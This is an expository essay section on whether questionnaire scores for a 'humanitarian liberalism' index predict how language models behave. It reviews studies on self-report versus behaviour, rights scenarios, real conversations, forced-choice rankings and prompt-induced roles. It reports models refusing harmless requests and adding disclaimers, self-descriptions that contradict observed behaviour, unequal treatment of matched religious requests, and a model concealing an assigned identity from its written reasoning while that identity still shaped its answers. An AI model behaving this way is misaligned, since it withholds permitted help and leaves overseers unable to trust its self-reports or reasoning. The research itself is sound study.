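A simpler analysis avoids the flaw by comparing each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints. The best match was usually weak too, with a median correlation of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. The models may have different priorities from people, or they may just be bad at ordering 140 statements in one reply, which is a hard task. When the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1 at temperature zero, its new average ranking correlated at only 0.10 with the old one.

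### Whether answers predict conduct

The most direct evidence on behaviour comes from Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He suspected that earlier questionnaires had predicted behaviour badly because they used traits designed for people. So he wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each.

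The items formed five highly consistent scales, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, and the same five appeared when Contreras split the data in half. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the same five traits, and three language models rated all of them.

The two sets of raters largely agreed about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. People rated caution more reliably than any other trait, yet their ratings of it correlated with the models' self-descriptions at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. Verbosity was the only trait on which the self-descriptions and human ratings meaningfully agreed, with a correlation of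 0.40.

With 25 models, the estimate for any single trait is imprecise, but the average across traits is low enough to rule out a moderate link overall. The result also shows that a set of items can have a high alpha and pass every other internal check, yet predict almost nothing.

Political items may predict conduct better, because they don't ask a model to describe its own habits. When a model answers that the state should not ban offensive views, the answer is itself a small part of the conduct that interests researchers. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) provides some support, finding that four models' ratings of world leaders and countries correlated with a measure of their bias towards positive or negative misinformation. Questions probably predict conduct best when both concern the same narrow subject.

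Links between broad values and particular actions are usually weaker. GYROval cites two studies, one of them on donations, in which a model's values correlated with its choices at no more than about 0.3. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models label the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and a model's quiz scores did not significantly predict its errors. This is weak evidence against a link, because nearly all the models had similar scores, which would make a link hard to detect. Labelling articles also tests judgment more than values.

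#### Free text on limits to rights

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* comes closest to the subject of the index. In each of its 144 scenarios, a government restricts a right for some other benefit, for example by detaining terrorism suspects without charge. Models rated each restriction from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) and also wrote a paragraph that GPT-4.1 scored on the same scale.

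The paper compares the models' numerical and paragraph answers with ratings from its four students. None of the 11 models differed significantly from the students when answering with numbers, but nine did when writing paragraphs. Eight of those nine accepted restrictions more readily than the students did. The paper takes this as a sign that models which look well calibrated on a scale diverge in natural writing.

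The averages don't support that conclusion very well. Models were 0.22 points more accepting than the students with numbers and 0.29 points with paragraphs, so the overall gap hardly changed. What changed was the position of individual models:

| Model | Difference from students, numbers | Difference from students, paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.24 | +0.85 |
| GPT-4o | +0.34 | +0.18 |
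| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.14 | −0.60 |

Claude and Llama would have scored nearly the same on a questionnaire, but their paragraphs were almost one and a half points apart, a large difference on a five-point scale. Someone using the questionnaire scores to choose a model for summarizing asylum cases would have missed this difference, which is the most important fact for that choice.

#### Values in real conversations

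In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values Claude expresses to real users. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for more than facts. They then had Claude itself list the values expressed in its replies. For instance, if a user complained about a job and Claude suggested reshaping the role, it might list "personal agency".

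"Values in the Wild" found 3,307 different values in Claude's conversations. The most common were helpfulness (in 23 percent of conversations), professionalism (23 percent) and transparency (17 percent). Few human value questionnaires include anything like thoroughness, which is also on the list, and an index of humanitarian liberalism would miss almost all of these values.

Moral values appeared most clearly when Claude opposed what a user wanted. It strongly resisted in 3 percent of conversations, typically when someone was trying to get harmful content, and tended to express values such as harm prevention when it did. In supportive conversations it often repeated the user's own values, so some of the values the method records are the user's. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness in its own replies, although human reviewers accepted nearly 99 percent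 of the values in a sample.

They doubt that a model's score for a human value such as hedonism reveals much about its behaviour. Their study doesn't test this, because they didn't compare the conversations with questionnaire scores.

#### Forced choices between people and countries

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* takes the opposite approach and makes models choose. It presents two people, companies or countries and asks, for example, which one the model trusts more or whose growing influence it would welcome. The models include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. Each gives a brief reason and a choice, and sees every pair in both orders. The Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into strengths, which the researchers convert to the Elo scale used in chess:

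Elo = 1500 + 400 × strength / ln(10)

A lead of 100 points means the model would pick the higher-ranked option about 64 percent of the time. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), who built the dashboard, report clear differences in whom the models favor.

One question about pairs of people is "Who do you care about more?" A humanitarian liberal who is equally concerned for everyone would answer "neither", but the instructions call for a choice and the scoring drops refusals. The formula produces a ranking even when a respondent is almost indifferent, so small gaps in the ranking are not evidence of favoritism, though large ones could be.

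#### Where the methods agree

The rights scenarios and the real conversations both suggest that preventing harm strongly influences models when values conflict. In the conversations, Claude expressed harm prevention when it resisted users, and in the scenarios, most models accepted limits on rights more readily after a natural disaster than in normal times. Both findings fit the invented model's scores of 94 on the humanitarian half and 58 on the liberal half. But Claude Sonnet 4 also defended rights more firmly in its paragraphs than any other model, so concern about harm does not have to weaken support for liberty.

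The methods give different results on how much models take sides. Claude's conversations mostly consisted of helping whoever was asking, while the dashboard shows models with definite favorites. The results concern different models, but both could be true of one model, since users rarely ask a chatbot which of two politicians it trusts.

A model could fully support religious freedom on a questionnaire and still favor one religion over another when answering ordinary requests. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models the same request about matched subjects from the left and right. GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity and its institutions when asked to attack the religion, but when asked to attack Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and criticized certain laws and movements instead.

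The leading models scored between 25 and 47 percent on a measure of whether the two replies used similar rhetoric. The scores may be this low partly because the grader had a list of 38 manipulative techniques to look for. Also, not everyone will accept that every pair of subjects is equivalent.

None of these studies gave models an index like this one and then observed the same models doing practical tasks. A proper test would give a few dozen models the six items, then have them summarize asylum claims, moderate offensive posts and draft police guidelines. If models that score high on the refugee item also write fairer summaries of asylum claims, that would be evidence that the item measures what it is named for.

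### Disposition, default role or training text

Even if a score predicts how a model behaves, it could reflect a disposition of the model, a role the model plays by default, or the overall content of the text the model learned from.

A *disposition* is a lasting tendency that affects both answers and conduct in many settings. *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter on the research by Mazeika and colleagues behind the dashboard, takes roughly this view. Evidence for a disposition would include consistent trade-offs, answers that accurately predict conduct, and resistance to contrary instructions. It would count against a disposition if answers changed with irrelevant training or had no connection with conduct, as Kamal and Contreras found.

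An experiment by Phan and colleagues supports the disposition view. They trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to write about opposing political subjects in a balanced and helpful way. They then gave it forced choices between outcomes for different groups of people, which the training had not covered. Before the training, its choices implied that the lives of every non-white group were worth much less than white lives. Afterwards, the implied values were much closer to equal, and the gaps between religions, political groups and public figures also shrank.

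Forced choices and political writing appear to be related, because training the model on one changed the other. But the training may only have taught the model to treat any matched pair alike, and the result comes from a single model. A score is most useful if it reflects a disposition, because it can then help predict how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested.

On the *default role* reading, the model is playing a character, perhaps a polite, educated assistant, that a different prompt can replace. One test is to assign another role and measure how much the score changes. In the study of rights, models received prompts to act as staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the assigned role changed the average rating by 3.1 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B normally rejected most restrictions, with an average of 2.3, but endorsed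 nearly all of them as a defender of authority. Claude Sonnet 4's average stayed at 2.4 even in that role.

The same experiment therefore favors reading the score as a role for Gemma and as a disposition for Claude, at least in English, so the answer may differ between models. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) reports in its title that political structure depends on the prompt, which also fits the role reading.

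*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes earlier research in which ChatGPT's ordinary answers to the Political Compass correlated at 0.96 with the answers it gave as a Democrat and at −0.12 with those it gave as a Republican. That could mean that ChatGPT plays a Democrat by default, but a respondent with stable left-wing views would produce the same result. Reading a model's reasoning can reveal that an assigned political identity is influencing its answers, but not reliably. When the researchers told a model to hide its assigned identity, the model never mentioned the identity in its written reasoning, but the identity still influenced its answers.

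Giving a model a role can also change its answers unpredictably. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) measured how seven models' answers to a 40-item values questionnaire shifted under eight demographic conditions, covering traits such as politics, gender and education. At least six of the seven models shifted in the same direction in only 36 percent of cases. That is above the 12.5 percent expected by chance, but too low to predict one model's shift from another's.

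If the score describes a default role, it is still useful to people who use the default settings, since they mostly encounter that role. It is much less useful to a company that writes its own system prompt. The company would have to repeat the test with that prompt.

On the *training text* reading, the answers summarize what people have written. Evidence for this would be that base models already give the same answers, and that answers change with language the way published opinion does. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses two prompts that could also test this reading, one telling the model to answer as a typical human and the other telling it to answer as itself. Matching answers would suggest that the model is only reporting what people usually say.

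Some evidence already counts against a pure version of this reading. ChatGPT placed the typical American near the center of Pew's ideology scale and itself at the liberal end, so it was not just repeating its estimate of public opinion. Post-training can also change the answers substantially. Sakhawat and colleagues found that it moved Llama 3 70B from −0.5 to −4.2 on the economic axis of the Compass, where negative scores are left-wing, although the smaller 8B model moved by only 0.4 points. The lean may still have started in the training text.

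If a model's answers only reproduce opinions from newspaper columns and other training text, and don't reflect a disposition of the model, a high score is no reason to credit or blame the model for its values. The score may also predict little about what the model does as an agent, but it still describes the opinions that users will read. A student who asks whether rich countries should help poor ones gets the same reply in either case.

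The three readings can also describe stages of one process. Training text supplies many possible characters, post-training makes one of them the default, and more training may make that character so hard to displace that it is natural to call it a "disposition". Researchers can measure how far this process has gone by how strong a prompt is needed to change the model's answers.

### What to call the index

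The name "humanitarian liberalism" makes a score of 76 sound like a compliment. Few people want others to think them inhumane, and outside American politics "liberal" often just means tolerant. A critic could give the same six items a name that makes 76 sound like an accusation:

| Name | Items it fits | What a score of 76 suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian liberalism | All six | The model is kind and tolerant |
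| Limited government | All except foreign aid | The model distrusts state power |
| Softness on crime and borders | Refugees, prisons, due process | The model neglects public safety |
| Respect for state authority (scale reversed, so 76 becomes 24) | All except foreign aid | The model has no respect for the law |

The label "limited government" fits surprisingly well, because five of the six items concern things a state should not do to people, such as banning their opinions or jailing them without trial. American conservatives who dislike the sound of "humanitarian liberalism" might be pleased by a model's score of 76 on "limited government", even though the model's answers are the same under either label.

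A name can also change the numbers, because designers tend to drop items that don't fit it. The items on prisons and due process count half, so dropping foreign aid lowers the maximum from 5 points to 4. The invented model then gets 2.80 points, for a score of 70, and the experts get 3.00, for a score of 75, so the model no longer matches them. With only the three items about crime and borders, the model scores 88 and the experts still score 75. A team that started with the hostile name would therefore have found the model much "softer" than the experts, while a team that started with the original name would have found no difference.

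Zheng and colleagues named two patterns in their data "Empathic Protection" and "Civic Decency" after an expert review, and both names flatter the people who hold those views. Even a neutral name can mislead. The "libertarian" end of the Political Compass, for example, may mostly reflect cultural progressivism in models.

A designer can test an index's name by showing the items, without the name, to people with different politics and asking each to suggest one. If progressives propose "compassion" and conservatives propose "weakness", the items measure something that both groups recognize but judge differently, and a plain description is safer. "Support for aid, asylum, humane prisons, free speech, private freedom and fair trials" is a clumsy name, but it describes the six answers without judging the model's character.
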